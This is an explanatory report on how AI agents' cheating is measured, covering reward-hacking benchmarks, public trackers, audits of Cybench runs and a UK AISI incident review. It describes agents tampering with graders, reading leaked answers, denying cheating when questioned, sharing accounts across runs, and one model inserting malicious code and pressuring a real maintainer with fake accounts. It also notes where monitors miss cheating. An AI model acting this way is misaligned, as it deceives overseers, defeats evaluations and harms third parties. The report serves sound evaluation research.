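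A model's written reasoning sometimes reveals that it is cheating. In Thaman's benchmark, 72% of the cheating runs with visible reasoning included an explicit rationale, usually that the shortcut was a sensible way to save time. A monitor that read only the reasoning would miss the other 28%. Asking the model afterwards is less reliable. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested five models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

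Some collections of transcripts are too large for even a model to read in full, so reviewers filter them first. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for tests in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found no further incidents of similar severity, though it could only find incidents that left one of the signs the scan looked for.

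### Benchmarks of cheating

The Reward Hacking Benchmark, which Thaman published in May 2026, measures how often language-model agents cheat. It has four families of tasks: building a data pipeline, investigating logs, speeding up a program and reconstructing records from several files. Each family has six steps, and an honest solution always exists. The instructions don't mention cheating or monitoring. A program searches the log of commands and files for six kinds of exploit, including tampering with the grader, reading leaked answers and faking the results of an earlier step. Thaman checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand, and found exploits in 47 of the flagged runs and none of the unflagged ones.

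The benchmark covered 13 models, all of them now superseded. Each task had a standard version and a hard one, which required more honest work but offered the same opportunities to cheat. For five of the models, the share of runs with an exploit was:

| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
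| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

All 13 models cheated more often on harder tasks, so a low rate of cheating on easy tasks is weak evidence of a low rate on hard ones. Cheating also increased sharply at the fifth step in a chain of tasks, the first step where the agent can't check its own work against the grader's criteria.

For current models, the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker on December 1, 2026. The reward-hacking test in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal adds that the scenarios use 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. The rates below come from Gray Swan and, for the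 Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash, from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

| Model | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

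The average can hide a serious weakness. A model that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, about the same as a model that cheated occasionally in all of them. That score would badly mislead a company that planned to use the first model for work resembling the scenario where it cheated.

### Whether a lower rate means better behaviour

A measured rate depends on the model, the opportunities the environment offers and the method of detection. When Thaman restricted the agents' access to files and made the grader stricter, the average rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, although the models were the same and solved almost as many tasks. Someone who tested last year's model in the original environment and this year's in the restricted one could easily credit the new model with the improvement.

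*BAITBENCH* (2026) put known shortcuts into machine learning tasks, and judges found reward hacking in 57.1% of runs by seven leading agents. Because human and model judges can be unreliable, Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, planted shortcuts whose use a program can detect. This makes the count of planted hacks more trustworthy, but the program may miss an agent that invents a different trick.

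The amount of cheating found may also depend on how closely runs are examined. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 22 models on 23 tasks from the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench. Earlier audits had found cheating in 0.3% of logs and in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis had all 1,518 runs examined individually and found that 37.1% of passes under the ordinary instructions involved cheating. Excluding those passes lowered the average success rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. The audits didn't cover the same runs, so closer scrutiny may explain only part of the difference.

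The same study also tested instructions telling the models not to cheat. With the strictest instructions, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the test infrastructure. A detector that watched only web searches would have overstated the improvement.

A tester can check whether a new model really behaves better by running it and an older model on new scenarios, using the same environment and detector. If the old model often cheats and the new one rarely does, the improvement is probably real. If neither cheats, the scenarios may offer too few opportunities to cheat. In either case, the tester should read some of the runs that the detector did not flag.

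### An attack outside the test plan

In July 2026, UK AISI was comparing two simulated networks used to test hacking ability. Agents had to solve a challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. The institute deliberately gave them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block misuse. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents acted against real people or organisations. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

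In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of harm. A check on whether the agent had found the protected data would have revealed none of this. The institute found out when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff then reviewed all the runs, using automated scans and manual reading.

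One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. The runs were therefore not independent, although any estimate of a failure rate would have assumed they were. The institute wrote that it had not expected behaviour this extensive and severe. Some task instructions were wrong and made the challenge look impossible to solve legitimately, but agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs.

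The institute's investigation, published in October, examined whether the model had mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation with simulated responses, so that nothing reached the real internet. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run they observed. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. When they asked the model directly, it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person, so a tester who had only interviewed it would have expected it to stop.

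This kind of attack had been a surprise, and Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated scenarios to look for it in eight models. The scenarios weren't designed to catch agents sharing accounts with each other. A model that recognises a test may behave well for that reason alone, so its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of how it will act elsewhere. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain why the newer Claude Opus 5.5 did better.

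A system's users may be the first to see behaviour that no test covered. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A language model sorted the complaints, and nobody has verified the events they describe. Only 6% fall under reward hacking, while 43% fall under "overeagerness" and 17% under destructive actions, so a tester who looks only for cheating would miss most of what these users complained about. The collection can't show how often any of this happens, because it doesn't include the runs that nobody complained about.
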